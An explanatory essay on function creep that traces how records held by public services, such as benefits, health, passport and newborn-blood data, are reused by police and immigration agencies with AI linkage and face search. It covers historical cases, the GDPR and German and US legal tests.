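# Function Creep from Public Services to Policing: Data and AI Repurposed for Security

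## Why public services hold the data that police want

Governments keep records on the people they serve. Pensions offices hold the names and bank details of the people they pay, clinics hold diagnoses, tax offices hold incomes, land registries hold the names of owners, and passport offices hold photographs of faces. Police forces, immigration authorities and intelligence agencies can use nearly all of this, and in many countries they have asked for it. Scholars use the term "function creep" for the gradual, contestable extension of a data system beyond its original purpose. Officials did this with card files long before computers, but software that matches records, compares faces and ranks people has made the data much more useful to these agencies, which puts more pressure on the rules that keep public services and policing apart.

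### Why the records are so good

Police files mostly cover people the police have already dealt with. Britain's Police National Database holds around 20 million photographs of people whom officers have arrested or taken an interest in. The passport database holds more than 58 million and the immigration database about 92 million, according to *"Skyrocketing" scale of UK police's Secret Facial Recognition Searches*, which the campaign group Privacy International based on freedom of information requests.

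Public services tend to hold more accurate personal data than police do, largely because of incentives. People rarely choose to give police their details, but they come to a public service wanting something, and they usually get it only if their details are right. A claimant who gives an old address misses the letter about her payments. A patient with the wrong date of birth may receive somebody else's test results. A buyer who doesn't register a land purchase risks losing out to someone who registers first. Passport applicants have to supply a sharp, evenly lit, full-face picture, the kind that face-matching software handles best. Tax offices can also check their records against the wages that employers report separately. Public records still contain errors. GP practices in England have more registered patients than the country has residents, because patients who move or die often stay on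 the lists.

A current address is probably the most useful item in a file for finding someone. In *Population Registration, Social Planning, and the Discourse on Privacy Protection*, the historian Larry Frohman (2015) contrasts the one-off census, which starts to go out of date at once, with the continuous knowledge of individuals that a modern state needs. At the start of the 1970s, West Germany set out to link its local population registries into a national system, which its promoters presented as a tool of social planning. Police and intelligence agencies wanted electronic access to it through INPOL, the police information system that went live in November 1972. By then, officials were already writing about the "security aspects" of the registration bill. One practical reason was that the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, had been burgling registry offices for blank identity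 cards and the seals to authenticate them.

One register can serve different users. *The German National Registration System*, an article written during the Allied occupation, recommends the same German files to war-crimes investigators looking for witnesses, relief workers counting children and the elderly, and planners studying migration.

### What AI adds

AI mainly adds record linkage, face search and risk scoring. Record linkage matches entries in different databases that appear to concern the same person, despite misspellings, maiden names and old addresses. Matching a health-insurance record to an immigration file, for example, can give an agent an address to visit. Face search compares one image with every image in a database and returns the likeliest matches. British police searched passport photographs this way twice in 2020 and 417 times in 2023. Risk scoring rates people or households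 by how well their records fit a pattern. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined benefit, tax and housing records to flag people for fraud investigation, until a court in The Hague stopped it in 2020.

Before linkage, face search and scoring tools, police usually requested data about a particular person. A detective with a name would write to the benefits office and get back an address. The whole benefits file would have been little help because nobody had time to read it. With linkage software, an agency can check every entry against its own lists overnight and find people it had never thought to ask about. Face search has to go through everyone on file because police don't have a name to look up. Scoring also needs the whole file because a score is meaningful only in comparison with other people's.

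In January 2026, officials who run Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, sent the US immigration service, ICE, a dataset on millions of people, including many in the country legally. A court had allowed them to share only certain details of immigrants without lawful status. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* reports that ICE passed the dataset to Palantir, an analytics firm. Palantir operates an app that shows ICE agents the addresses of noncitizens they may deport. Rules about handing over records are often written for requests that name a person and give a reason for suspecting them, which a request for millions of records does not do.

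### Registers in wartime

A state with enough clerks can repurpose administrative records without computers. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) recounts that in 1938 the head of the Dutch statistics bureau reported good progress on a population register that would follow each resident "from cradle to grave". He wanted it to simplify municipal administration and improve social research. In February 1941, under German occupation, the Dutch authorities ordered all Jews to register with their municipality. Clerks added the answers to the ordinary register and put tabs on the cards of those who had registered so that they could pull them quickly. By August they had 160,820 registrations, including people with a single Jewish grandparent. Anne Frank House's *All Jews need to register* quotes Friedrich Wimmer, the SS officer in charge, as saying that tying the scheme to the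 everyday register would let officials learn at once when somebody moved.

Seltzer and Anderson give the death rate of Dutch Jews as 73 per cent, against 40 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France. A comparison between countries cannot isolate the effect of a register, because occupation regimes, escape routes and local police also differed. Their comparison within the occupied Netherlands is more informative. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and the best explanation Seltzer and Anderson can find is that many refugees avoided registering. Refugees from Germany also had a better idea of the danger, which may have helped them in other ways. The Dutch resistance thought the register mattered. In 1943 a group that forged identity cards set fire to Amsterdam's registry, because officials could check the forgeries against it. Anne Frank House's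 *The resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam* puts the loss at 15 per cent of the data.

The Germans and their collaborators located victims through paper lists from Jewish communities, parishes, tax offices and police, and through neighbours. Popular accounts tend to exaggerate the role of punch-card machines, which tabulated census totals and tracked prisoners already in the camps, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims*. Historians dispute how useful the censuses were to the Nazis. According to the research group Tracing the Past, the 1939 German census included a card on each resident's four grandparents, and by 1942 officials had gathered the cards of households with Jewish ancestry for the Reich Genealogy Office. Götz Aly and Karl-Heinz Roth argued in the 1980s that such methods were central to Nazi racial policy. Two later historians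 of the Austrian count replied that its data were largely out of date before clerks finished processing them. That objection is much weaker for a register that clerks update whenever somebody moves.

### Purpose limitation and the 1983 judgment

Purpose limitation is the rule that data collected for one stated purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. If a woman gives her address to receive a pension, the police are not entitled to it merely because another government office holds it. International guidelines included the idea by 1980, and it gained constitutional force in West Germany in 1983.

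West Germany's parliament approved a census in 1982 without controversy, but early in 1983 a boycott movement spread across the country, and a survey for the interior ministry that autumn found that half of respondents opposed the census for fear of misuse. Frohman's *Only Sheep Let Themselves Be Counted* (2012), a history of the boycott, attributes the protest partly to memories of Nazi rule but more to the arrival of computers and linked databases. The Federal Constitutional Court suspended the census two weeks before the count.

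The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) argues from automatic data processing and, in the court's English translation, does not mention the Nazi registers. The judges reasoned that the significance of a piece of information depends on how the state can use and link it, so no data can count as insignificant once computers are involved. When the state compels people to hand over personal data, as it does for taxes and social benefits, the legislature must specify the purposes precisely, and officials may not stockpile identifiable data for purposes yet to be defined. The judges required protection against other uses, expressly including those that arise when one agency gives another administrative help. They also worried that people who cannot tell what the authorities know about them may stay away from demonstrations.

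In its 1983 census judgment, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the census questions but struck down the clauses on sharing the answers, above all one that let municipalities use census returns to correct their civil registers. Parliament had tried to protect people by forbidding officials to use the information against the individual. The judges found this ban inadequate because registration offices had a duty to share data with other authorities, so citizens could not foresee where their answers would end up.

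A clear, proportionate statute that serves an overriding public interest can restrict the right, which leaves room for a parliament to authorise security uses openly. The judges treated statistics differently because nobody can list every future use of a census in advance, and required secrecy and early anonymisation instead. The government held its census in 1987 under a revised law, which survived a separate legal challenge. IAPP's *Privacy Law and History* (2013) traces how the court's principles entered the German data protection statute in 1990 and eventually the European directive of 1995.

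### Limits on collection, use and disclosure

A legislature can apply the principle at different points, and its choice affects what a determined security agency must do to get around it.

An agency cannot demand data that was never collected. Shortly after the Second World War, the Dutch authorities removed religion from both the census and the population register. A government with enough power can still order people to supply the information, as the German occupiers did in 1941. Limits on collection can also hinder programmes against discrimination, which depend on the figures. For this reason, some minority groups in Britain and the United States have campaigned for more detailed questions about themselves.

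A limit on use restricts what the holder may do with data it already has. The ban on using census answers against individuals was one example. It is hard for outsiders to check whether such limits are obeyed, because a breach may be only a query on an office computer.

A limit on disclosure governs handing data to another body. One body has to request the data and the other has to respond, which tends to leave a record. But such a limit can miss searches done on another body's behalf. When the Home Office searches its passport photographs for a police force, the force benefits from 58 million pictures without receiving a copy of the database, so a rule against handing over the database would not apply. In November 2026, the Home Office announced in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) that it intends to introduce a statutory framework for biometric technologies,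 with specific powers and an independent oversight body.

### Held, failed, untested

A safeguard held if it stopped a real attempt to use the data for security purposes. It failed if officials used or shared the data against the rule. If no attempt is known, the safeguard is untested, however strong it looks on paper.

The absence of known violations does not show that an untested safeguard has held. The US Census Bureau is a strong example. For decades it denied having released the names of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, when the government interned them. Seltzer and Anderson established in 2000 that the bureau had supplied block-by-block counts, but a year later they still had no definitive evidence about names.

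In 2007, two researchers had evidence that the U.S. Census Bureau had given out the names of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. They had found nothing in the bureau's own files, so they searched those of its parent agency, the Commerce Department. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* describes the memos they found there. On 4 August 1943, the Treasury Secretary requested the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area on behalf of the Secret Service, and the bureau complied within seven days. Seltzer, one of the researchers, took the speed as a sign that such requests were routine. The researchers also found references to five later requests from law enforcement or surveillance agencies, including the FBI. As late as 2006, 63 years after the release, the lack of a known case would have wrongly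 suggested that the bureau had never disclosed names.

The confidentiality rule was not in force in August 1943, so strictly it did not fail. Congress had lifted it in March 1942 through the Second War Powers Act, which the bureau had helped lobby for, as the Los Angeles Times (2007) reported from the two researchers' work. Lawmakers restored the rule in 1947. A safeguard can therefore have no recorded breach simply because it had been suspended.

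Misuse of records is also hard to detect. People do not notice when an officer opens their file, and neither the agency that shares it nor the police have much reason to disclose the transfer. The British passport searches came to light through freedom of information requests, which have not settled how many there were. Liberty Investigates' *Police secretly conducting facial recognition searches of passport database* counted 391 over five years, fewer than Privacy International later reported for 2023 alone. An untested safeguard deserves more confidence where an inspector reads the access logs or a court can compel documents.

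Finding a breach also does not show its full extent. In the Medicaid case, where the states suing the government could demand documents, ICE said in July 2026 that it had deleted the file it should not have had. But a wider search the next day found that half a dozen users still had copies, and the official responsible said he could not promise there were no others.

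## What function creep means

A court could deal with the Medicaid transfer because officials had overstepped limits a judge had set. Much reuse of public records breaks no identifiable rule, and critics who object to it usually call it "function creep". Hundreds of publications use the phrase every year, but when Koops, a legal scholar at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, set out to define it, he could find no earlier paper about the concept itself. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...".

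### Koops's definition

A system's "proper activity" is what it is supposed to do, which is narrower than what it can do. The *function creep* entry in a digital-ethics glossary from Utrecht illustrates this with a hammer, which can crush a skull but has the function of hitting nails. For a public register, the proper activity is usually stated in the statute or on the form people fill in.

A "transformative" change does more than make a system bigger. A benefits database that starts to cover a new allowance is still a benefits database. If detectives can search it for addresses, it has also become a tool for finding people. Koops argues that a change like this looks like a continuation of the system's existing use when it is really a break from it.

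The word "imperceptibly" is easy to misread, because the change needn't be secret. A minister can announce every step without ever admitting that the steps add up to a different system. In the abstract of an earlier version, Koops describes a change that is "insufficiently acknowledged as transformative" and therefore needs discussion. He uses this lack of acknowledgement to distinguish creep from innovation, which also gives systems new things to do.

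The new use is "contestable" because nobody acknowledged it or put it up for debate, so people who would have objected then may fairly object now. That doesn't make it wrong. Koops treats "function creep" as a pejorative that also calls for a debate, and that debate could end with everybody accepting the change.

Koops links function creep to several older ideas about why such changes happen. One is "reverse adaptation", Langdon Winner's 1977 term for people adjusting their ends to suit the means they have. The two-hundredfold growth in British police searches of passport photographs over three years looks like an example, since the number of crimes requiring such a search can hardly have grown as much. Another is the ratchet effect, where a step is easy to take and hard to reverse.

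### Is creep the exception?

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Arif Kornweitz objects that this way of talking treats the normal case as an exception. Engineers build face recognition and similar systems to be repurposed, so expansion is their "modus operandi". A model that counts tents in satellite pictures to estimate a refugee camp's population would presumably work as well for an army looking for the camp. The media scholar Mark Andrejevic had made a similar point about databases in a passage that Carrigan (2015) reproduces in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*. The tools that identify customers about to change phone company can also look for terrorists, which for Andrejevic makes repurposing "all but irresistible".

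Kornweitz argues that powerful institutions decide what counts as the purpose, and that when they label one departure from it "creep", they imply that they have everything else under control.

Koops has a decent answer to the charge about exceptions, because his definition does not require creep to be rare. A change can be routine and still transform a system without anybody saying so. If it is routine, the case is stronger for the remedies Kornweitz attributes to him, which are that operators should regularly review what a system does, argue why any change fits what it is supposed to do, and take steps to make the change more acceptable where needed.

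Parliament sets the purpose of a pension register or a census, and in Germany the 1983 census judgment obliges it to. Critics can then compare later uses with that purpose, whatever a software vendor or police chief thinks the system is for. This check is much weaker where the statute gives a purpose as vague as "better public services", or where the law already gives security agencies access. Kornweitz points out that broad police and intelligence mandates can override purpose limits altogether.

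Researchers also disagree about whether surveillance tools spread by their own logic. Bøge and Lauritsen, in *Reassembling surveillance creep*, contrast the view that they do with the work of Dahl and Sætnan, who attribute creep partly to creative users. The second view is more useful to lawmakers, because a rule can bind officials who find new uses for a tool.

Kornweitz's best example is the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, which keeps biometric data on the people it feeds and announced a partnership with Palantir to streamline its logistics. The agency said Palantir had no access to personal data, but Red Crescent workers in Syria still feared for their safety because the Assad government might now suspect them of supplying data to American agencies. The system was doing what it had always done, so there was no function creep by Koops's definition, but the possibility of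 a new use had still put people in danger. A government that checks only for actual changes of use would miss that danger.

### Neighbouring terms

Secondary use is the broadest of the related terms and implies no wrongdoing. It covers any use of data beyond the one that justified collecting them, such as research on hospital records. A secondary use can be open, debated and finished within months. *If you build it, they will come* (O'Doherty, Christofides and colleagues, 2016), a review of what later happens to health data, describes how Sweden temporarily amended its law after the 2004 Asian tsunami so that stored blood samples from newborns could help identify the dead.

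Mission creep occurs when the task of an organisation or operation grows. An immigration agency that takes up benefit fraud has expanded its mission even if its databases stay the same. People often use "mission creep" and "function creep" interchangeably, and an agency with a new mission does tend to look for new data.

Dual use describes a technology that suits both civilian and military purposes. Face-matching software is dual-use from the day an engineer finishes it. Function creep requires a later change in use, for example when a passport office begins running the software for the police and treats this as routine work.

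A disclosure under warrant concerns one record and one case, and does not change how the system operates. In Norway, a cancer patient suspected of an armed robbery died six months after the crime, and police asked a hospital for tissue samples to compare with DNA from the scene. The Norwegian Supreme Court refused the request, but even if it had agreed, the hospital's collection would still have been a medical one.

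Even a small standing arrangement is different. Parents in Texas sued the state health department over its use of newborn blood samples, and in 2009 it emerged that the department had given 800 of them to a US armed forces laboratory. The laboratory wanted them for a national database of mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers, to help with missing persons and cold cases. O'Doherty and colleagues stress that this was not a one-off. It meets every part of Koops's definition, because medical samples were used to build a forensic tool and the families learned of it through a lawsuit.

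### The Swedish blood archive

Sweden has kept dried blood samples from newborns since 1975. Nurses take a few drops to test for phenylketonuria, a metabolic disease that doctors need to catch in the first days of life, and for other rare conditions. Karolinska University Hospital, which runs the programme, tells parents that it stores the sample for further analysis, quality control, developing methods and research approved by an ethics committee.

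In September 2003 a man stabbed Sweden's foreign minister, Anna Lindh, who died the next day. Police had a suspect whose blood sample was in the archive. A prosecutor ordered the seizure of the sample and staff handed it over, according to *Uttalanden rörande förundersökningsledarskap samt möjligheten att förordna om beslag beträffande ett föremål*, a decision by the Parliamentary Ombudsman (JO). No court was involved in the seizure. The DNA matched, and a court later convicted Mijailo Mijailović of the murder. In December 2003 the health regulator criticised the hospital.

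This case fits the definition badly, though writers on function creep often cite it. The whole country was following the investigation, so the use was hardly imperceptible, and the archive did not become a police database. It was a one-off disclosure with a weaker check than a warrant. It is harder to say whether it set a precedent.

Police use of the archive seems not to have spread. Under the rules described in the Library of Congress's *The Use of DNA from Genealogy Sites to Solve Crimes in Sweden* (2020), police need a court order and reasonable grounds to suspect a particular person. By 2020 they had not used the archive in another criminal investigation. One reason is that police can take a sample by force from a suspect in custody, so the archive helps mainly when the suspect is missing or dead.

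In a 2018 aggravated assault case, Swedish police sought the victim's own tissue samples from Stockholm's medical biobank. A district court refused access, but an appeal court allowed it, and Riksåklagaren, the prosecutor-general, defended the search. Högsta domstolen, Sweden's Supreme Court, had to decide whether the biobank law blocked ordinary search powers. It refused access even though the victim had consented. The Library of Congress reads the ruling as confirming that police may reach the newborn archive only in exceptional circumstances. If the regulator was right about 2003, the safeguard failed then but held in 2018.

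### Changes made in the open

The same archive has grown through legislation. In the bill *Vissa ändringar som gäller PKU-biobanken* (Regeringen, 2019), the Swedish government proposed extending the programme to non-metabolic diseases and to children who were not tested as newborns, such as those born abroad. Few people would call that function creep, because the purpose was still medical and parliament could read the proposal before voting.

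A later bill from the Swedish government moved further from the original purpose. It proposed letting police compare suspects' faces and fingerprints with the Migration Agency's registers when investigating certain serious crimes, to help solve more cases. A 2026 proposal, reported by the property magazine Fastighetstidningen, would let police make comparisons with biometric data at the tax agency, which keeps the population register. Each proposal would change the purpose of a civilian register. But the government announced the changes beforehand, and a single announced change isn't function creep in Koops's sense, even if people object to it.

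Function creep can happen through a series of publicly announced changes. The legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi traces Swedish surveillance law from the 1970s in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The first preventive powers covered foreigners whom Sweden wanted to deport as terrorists but could not send back, usually three people a year at most. In the late 1980s two official inquiries rejected anything wider, and one called further exceptions "out of the question". When the government widened the powers in 2007, it cited the old act as proof that the change was not unprecedented. Parliament voted on all of this in public, but without an admission that the new law was a different sort of law, which is the failing that Koops describes.

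Naarttijärvi distinguishes function creep from "safeguard rollbacks", in which the purpose stays roughly the same but the protections shrink. In 2008, Sweden let its signals intelligence agency tap fibre-optic cables but barred the police from directing the work. Police units gained that power in 2013, on condition that they received nothing about matters already under criminal investigation. The condition was removed in 2019 because the government found it impractical, although a new rule kept the material out of criminal investigations. Someone looking only for new purposes could miss most of these changes.

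### From police to welfare, and security from the start

Koops's definition covers police tools that move into welfare as well as welfare tools that move into policing. One example is Samagra Vedika, the record-linking system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to check welfare claims, which has roots in police work. The fear in such cases is that software meant for suspects will decide who gets a ration card, rather than that a claimant's address will reach a detective.

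A related shift can happen without any new purpose. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) argues that function creep, understood as outward expansion, leaves out systems that keep the same institutional role while drifting from supporting claimants towards controlling them. The objection has some merit, though Koops's word "transformative" could probably cover the drift, but only if someone had recorded at the start how much of the system's job was support.

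Xinjiang's IJOP, the policing platform that pools civilian data on residents, was meant for security from the beginning, so the platform itself hasn't undergone function creep. Any creep is in the sources that feed it. Similarly, ICE's address app does what ICE wanted, but the use of Medicaid's records changed. A very intrusive system can therefore fall outside the concept entirely, and an official who replies "this is not function creep" may be correct without having justified the system.

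### The argument against, and the case for reuse

Critics of security reuse generally argue that people handed over their data because they had to or because they trusted the service. They say that reuse takes away people's control over that data, gives the state power over them, and will lead some of them to stop using the service.

The claim about trust is strong for newborn blood, which parents give for the sake of the baby's health. Supporters of reuse can point to the tsunami, after which Swedish lawmakers reasoned that identifying victims would greatly benefit their families and that the dead would have had no reason to object, though the decision had its critics. That reasoning doesn't extend to murderers, who would object. The better defence in the Lindh case is that a suspect's objection counts for little when police could lawfully take his saliva anyway. But that defence covers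 only a named suspect and doesn't justify searching everybody else's samples to find one.

On control, O'Doherty and colleagues observe that the consent people gave to health services never extended to legal or security uses. One reply is that narrow, published conditions let people foresee how their data may be used. *Legislation for forensic investigative genetic genealogy in Sweden* describes one such law, which lets police search DNA genealogy databases for relatives of an unknown offender. A prosecutor must approve the search, the crime must be murder or aggravated rape, there must be special reason to think the DNA is the perpetrator's, and less invasive methods must be unlikely to work. This is a good answer as long as the conditions last, but Naarttijärvi's history gives some reason to doubt that they will.

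The best argument for reuse is that it can help police solve crimes sooner. It can also reduce the need to collect new data. In October 2004 a man killed an eight-year-old boy and a 57-year-old woman in Linköping, leaving his DNA on the knife. Police tested 5,000 men who fitted the description but did not find him, because he ignored the invitation to come in. His blood was already in the newborn archive, but police could not use it without a named suspect. The case stayed open until a genealogist traced his relatives in 2020. Searching the archive might have spared the families most of those sixteen years, and spared 5,000 men the test.

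However, the archive holds dried blood, not ready-made DNA profiles. Police would have had to analyse samples from a great many boys to find one killer, though far fewer if they had started with those born in Linköping, as he was. Once the profiles existed, other detectives would ask for them too. The claim about power matters most here, because electronic collections can outlive the political conditions in which people agreed to them, as O'Doherty and colleagues argue, citing the Dutch population register. A court can restrain police, as Sweden's did in 2018, but nobody asked a court in 2003, when a minister had been killed and the country was watching.

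Researchers have measured how far people avoid services that share data with the police, but mostly in countries other than Sweden. According to *Neonatal Screening for CAH in Sweden*, virtually all Swedish newborns still take part in the screening, although parents can opt out, so one famous case of police use evidently didn't lead many parents to refuse. This is weak evidence of how parents would respond to routine police searches, because that case was a single use and refusing the test would put the baby at risk.

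The search for missing children shows the conflict. A child abducted by a parent will probably appear on a school roll or a clinic's list before appearing in any police file, and most people would want the police to check those records. But a parent who expects the police to check them may keep the child away from school and the clinic.

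## When data protection law allows a new purpose

Data protection law usually sets conditions on new uses of personal data rather than banning them, and these conditions differ so much between countries that the same police request can be lawful in one and unlawful in another. Suppose the police are investigating night-time arson attacks on several blocks of flats in one district and have no suspect. They ask the housing-benefit office for the names and addresses of all claimants in the district so that software can compare the list with police files. The claimants gave the office their addresses to get help with the rent.

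### Two routes under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers the benefit office. Article 5(1)(b) lets an organisation collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids later processing that is incompatible with them. A new purpose can therefore be compatible with the original ones.

Article 6(4) lists factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one, and here only the safeguards favour the police. The office must consider how closely the two purposes are linked, and catching an arsonist has little to do with paying rent. It must consider the context, especially its relationship with the claimants, who can't get the benefit without giving an address. It must also consider the nature of the data. An address is less sensitive than a diagnosis or a criminal record, though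 being on this list suggests that someone is poor. Finally, it must weigh the consequences for claimants, who may be visited by detectives, and any safeguards, such as a promise to delete every name that doesn't match.

In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case about a Hungarian internet provider that had copied customers' details into a test database. It held that the factors require a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the original purpose and the new one. Fixing the provider's own systems could meet that standard, but the arson request almost certainly could not.

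An organisation may also reuse data without passing the compatibility test if the person consents, or if a law authorises the new use and is a necessary and proportionate way of protecting one of the objectives in Article 23. These include national security, public security, the investigation of crime, and taxation. A parliament can therefore authorise an incompatible use, as the German judges accepted in 1983. If the law also restricts people's rights, for instance by excusing the office from telling claimants, Article 23 requires it to set out matters such as the categories of data, the safeguards against abuse and the storage period.

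Necessity and proportionality are separate tests. A measure is necessary if it helps to achieve the aim and nothing less intrusive would work as well. The police would have to explain why they need data on every claimant when they could start with residents who have a record of arson. A necessary measure can still be disproportionate if it intrudes too much for what it is likely to achieve. Setting fire to occupied buildings is a very serious crime, but nothing suggests that the culprit claims housing benefit, so the list may achieve very little.

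The GDPR does not ban bulk requests outright, but Recital 31, part of its explanatory preamble, advises that authorities' requests be written, reasoned and occasional, and not cover an entire filing system. The police could reply that one district is only part of the register. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled on a Latvian tax authority's demand for regular data on car advertisements from a classified-ads website. The court allowed such demands in principle, provided the authority had a legal basis and asked for no more data, over no longer a period, than its specific purpose required.

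### Once the police have the list

Police handling of the list falls under another EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. Article 4(2) lets police use data for a different law-enforcement purpose if the law authorises them to process the data for that purpose and the processing is necessary and proportionate to it. The Directive has no equivalent of the GDPR's list of factors. If the fraud squad wanted the claimants' addresses a year after the fires, it would have to show that it had a legal power to use them and that the use was necessary and proportionate, but it would not have to show any link with the arson case.

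The Court of Justice at least requires a new check each time data are used for a new purpose. In a Bulgarian case decided in 2022, investigators had recorded a man's details as a victim, and prosecutors later used them against him. The judges treated the prosecution as a new purpose that had to satisfy Article 4(2). How strict the check is depends on national law, since a broad police statute will authorise almost any purpose.

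### Hypothetical re-collection

German constitutional law adds a stricter test for police data, which the Federal Constitutional Court set out in full in a 2016 judgment on the powers of the federal criminal police, the BKA. An agency may keep using data for the same task, to protect the same interests, without a new justification. Any other use is a change of purpose. The new use must protect interests important enough, or help solve crimes serious enough, that the constitution would allow police to collect the data again by comparably intrusive means. Lawyers call this test "hypothetical re-collection".

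The rule the judges adopted is slightly less strict than its label suggests. Police needn't show the degree of danger that a new wiretap would require, as long as the data contain a specific lead in the individual case. The full threshold applies only to data obtained by bugging homes or hacking devices, which the Court considers the deepest intrusions.

This test gives claimants limited protection against the arson request, because it was designed for the products of surveillance and police could get most of the same addresses from the municipal registration office without any surveillance. The main protection is a separate principle, which the judges compare to a double door: the office holding the data needs a legal power to release them, and the police need a legal power to obtain them.

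Germany's Social Code mostly bars the office from sharing its records with police. It treats housing-benefit records as confidential social data, but lets an office give police a person's current address on request "in the individual case". That wording doesn't cover a list of everyone in a district. The Code also allows disclosure for a lawful dragnet search, in which police compare outside databases to find people who share features they expect the offender to have.

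After the attacks of 11 September 2001, police in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia ran a dragnet for "sleeper" terrorists. They obtained data on about 5.2 million people from universities, registration offices and the register of foreigners, and searched it for Muslim men of student age. They are not known to have found any sleepers. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court held that police may run a preventive dragnet only when there is a concrete danger to something as important as life or the security of the state, and that a general fear of terrorism is not enough.

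The criminal procedure code allows dragnets to solve past crimes if they are on a list of serious offences, which includes arson. A judge must normally order the search, which is allowed only if other methods are much less promising. The police would also have to explain why they expect the arsonist to be a benefit claimant. If they had only a map of the fires, a judge should refuse.

### The 2023 ruling on police data analysis

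Hesse and Hamburg passed laws that let police run automated analysis across the data they store. Hesse was the first German state to buy Palantir's analysis software, Gotham, and its police used an adapted version called hessenDATA. The civil-liberties group GFF and several allies filed a constitutional complaint against Hesse's law.

The Federal Constitutional Court found in *Automated data analysis* (2023) that analysing stored data interferes with the rights of everyone whose data the software processes, even if the police collected all of it lawfully. The court held that the seriousness of the interference depends partly on how intrusively the police first obtained the data, so the rules on purpose limitation and change of purpose apply. It also depends on the analysis itself, because software can turn scattered entries into new knowledge about a person. The analysis is more intrusive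 when it uses more data and more varied data, and when police have more freedom to choose the method.

Police may carry out highly intrusive analysis only when there is an identifiable danger to especially important interests, such as life or liberty. Legislators can set a lower threshold if they sufficiently limit the data and methods used. According to an expert's evidence to the Bundestag, the ruling also excludes comprehensive personality profiles. Hesse and Hamburg had combined broad powers with a low threshold, so police could analyse data to prevent serious crimes before any such danger had emerged. Hamburg's provision became void at once, while Hesse's remained in force under tighter conditions until the end of September 2023.

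If the police added the claimant list to such a platform, its analysis would cover thousands of people who had given no cause for suspicion. The software could link a claimant to an old witness statement, a neighbour's arrest and a car seen near a fire. Under the ruling, this would make the analysis more intrusive and therefore harder to justify.

The Court enforced purpose limitation in this case by striking down laws that breached it. But the software stayed in use, and Hesse's parliament passed a revised law in the summer of 2023. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes a wave of similar legislation at federal and state level. Bäuerle notes that the Court had already ruled on the information powers of security agencies almost three dozen times, and that it again asked for the law to be fixed without rejecting the tool itself.

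### New German laws and new complaints

Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why lawmakers have made so little use of the Court's guidance. The judges explained at length how a legislature can make analysis less intrusive, above all by choosing which databases to include. The reluctance is easier to understand from a police point of view, because a platform is useful largely for the unexpected links it finds between databases, and excluding a database removes some of those links.

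Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that the laws fail before anyone runs a search. Police merge data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool, and the laws set no threshold for adding a person's data and no deadline for deleting it. The Court has shown some sympathy for this argument. In October 2024 it ruled against parts of the BKA's powers to store data on accused people in the shared police system, because the law lacked an adequate threshold and storage limits.

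Two of the new laws already face complaints. GFF (2025) challenged Bavaria's analysis power in July 2025, and the revised Hesse law is also before the Court. The Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association that often advises German courts, submitted evidence in the Hesse case in March 2026. *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026) covers loosely worded rules on method, the difficulty of auditing the software and the use of outside data, the last of which matters most for benefit records.

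According to Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, federal government bills would also extend automated analysis to the BKA and the federal police, without addressing the risk that officers looking for one item will screen the entire pool of data. A further bill would add analysis and biometric searches to the criminal procedure code. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, criticises this bill for setting low thresholds and not requiring a judge's approval, which is already required for dragnet searches. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, points out that such analysis tools usually count as high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act.

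An expert opinion to Berlin's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus, blames legislators for leaving judges to set the limits and then copying those limits into statutes. As a result, police in Hesse relied on an unconstitutional provision for about five years, from the state's first law in 2018 to the Court's ruling in 2023.

### Routine use in the United States

The US Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from disclosing a person's record without written consent, subject to a list of exceptions. The most flexible exception is "routine use", which the Act defines as a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The agency decides what is compatible. It must publish a notice in the Federal Register describing the use and the kinds of recipient, and allow 30 days for comments. It may then begin disclosing records for that use without approval from Congress or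 a court.

Judges disagree about what makes a new purpose compatible with the original one. In 1989 a federal appeals court considered the Naval Investigative Service's disclosure of a file on a Marine reservist to the immigration service, his civilian employer. The court required "some meaningful degree of convergence" between the two purposes and found none. In 1993 another appeals court suggested that a disclosure qualifies as long as it isn't actually incompatible, a reading that would allow nearly any disclosure an agency has announced.

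Another exception allows disclosure for law enforcement if the head of the requesting agency asks in writing and specifies the portion of the record wanted and the investigation it is for. A separate, stricter statute governs tax returns. The Privacy Act protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents, which leaves out many of the people immigration agents are looking for.

The Privacy Act probably wouldn't cover the arson request, because local agencies run most American housing assistance and the Act's disclosure rules bind federal agencies. Congress wrote a separate rule for local housing agencies in 1996. They must give an officer a recipient's current address, Social Security number and photograph if the officer supplies the recipient's name and states that the person is, for example, a fugitive or has information the officer needs. The rule doesn't help officers who want a list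 of names. Those officers could ask the federal housing department, which holds its own tenant data but is bound by the Act. Federal agencies often publish a routine use that lets them disclose records indicating a breach of the law, but a list of tenants doesn't indicate one, so the department would need a broader notice or a specific written request.

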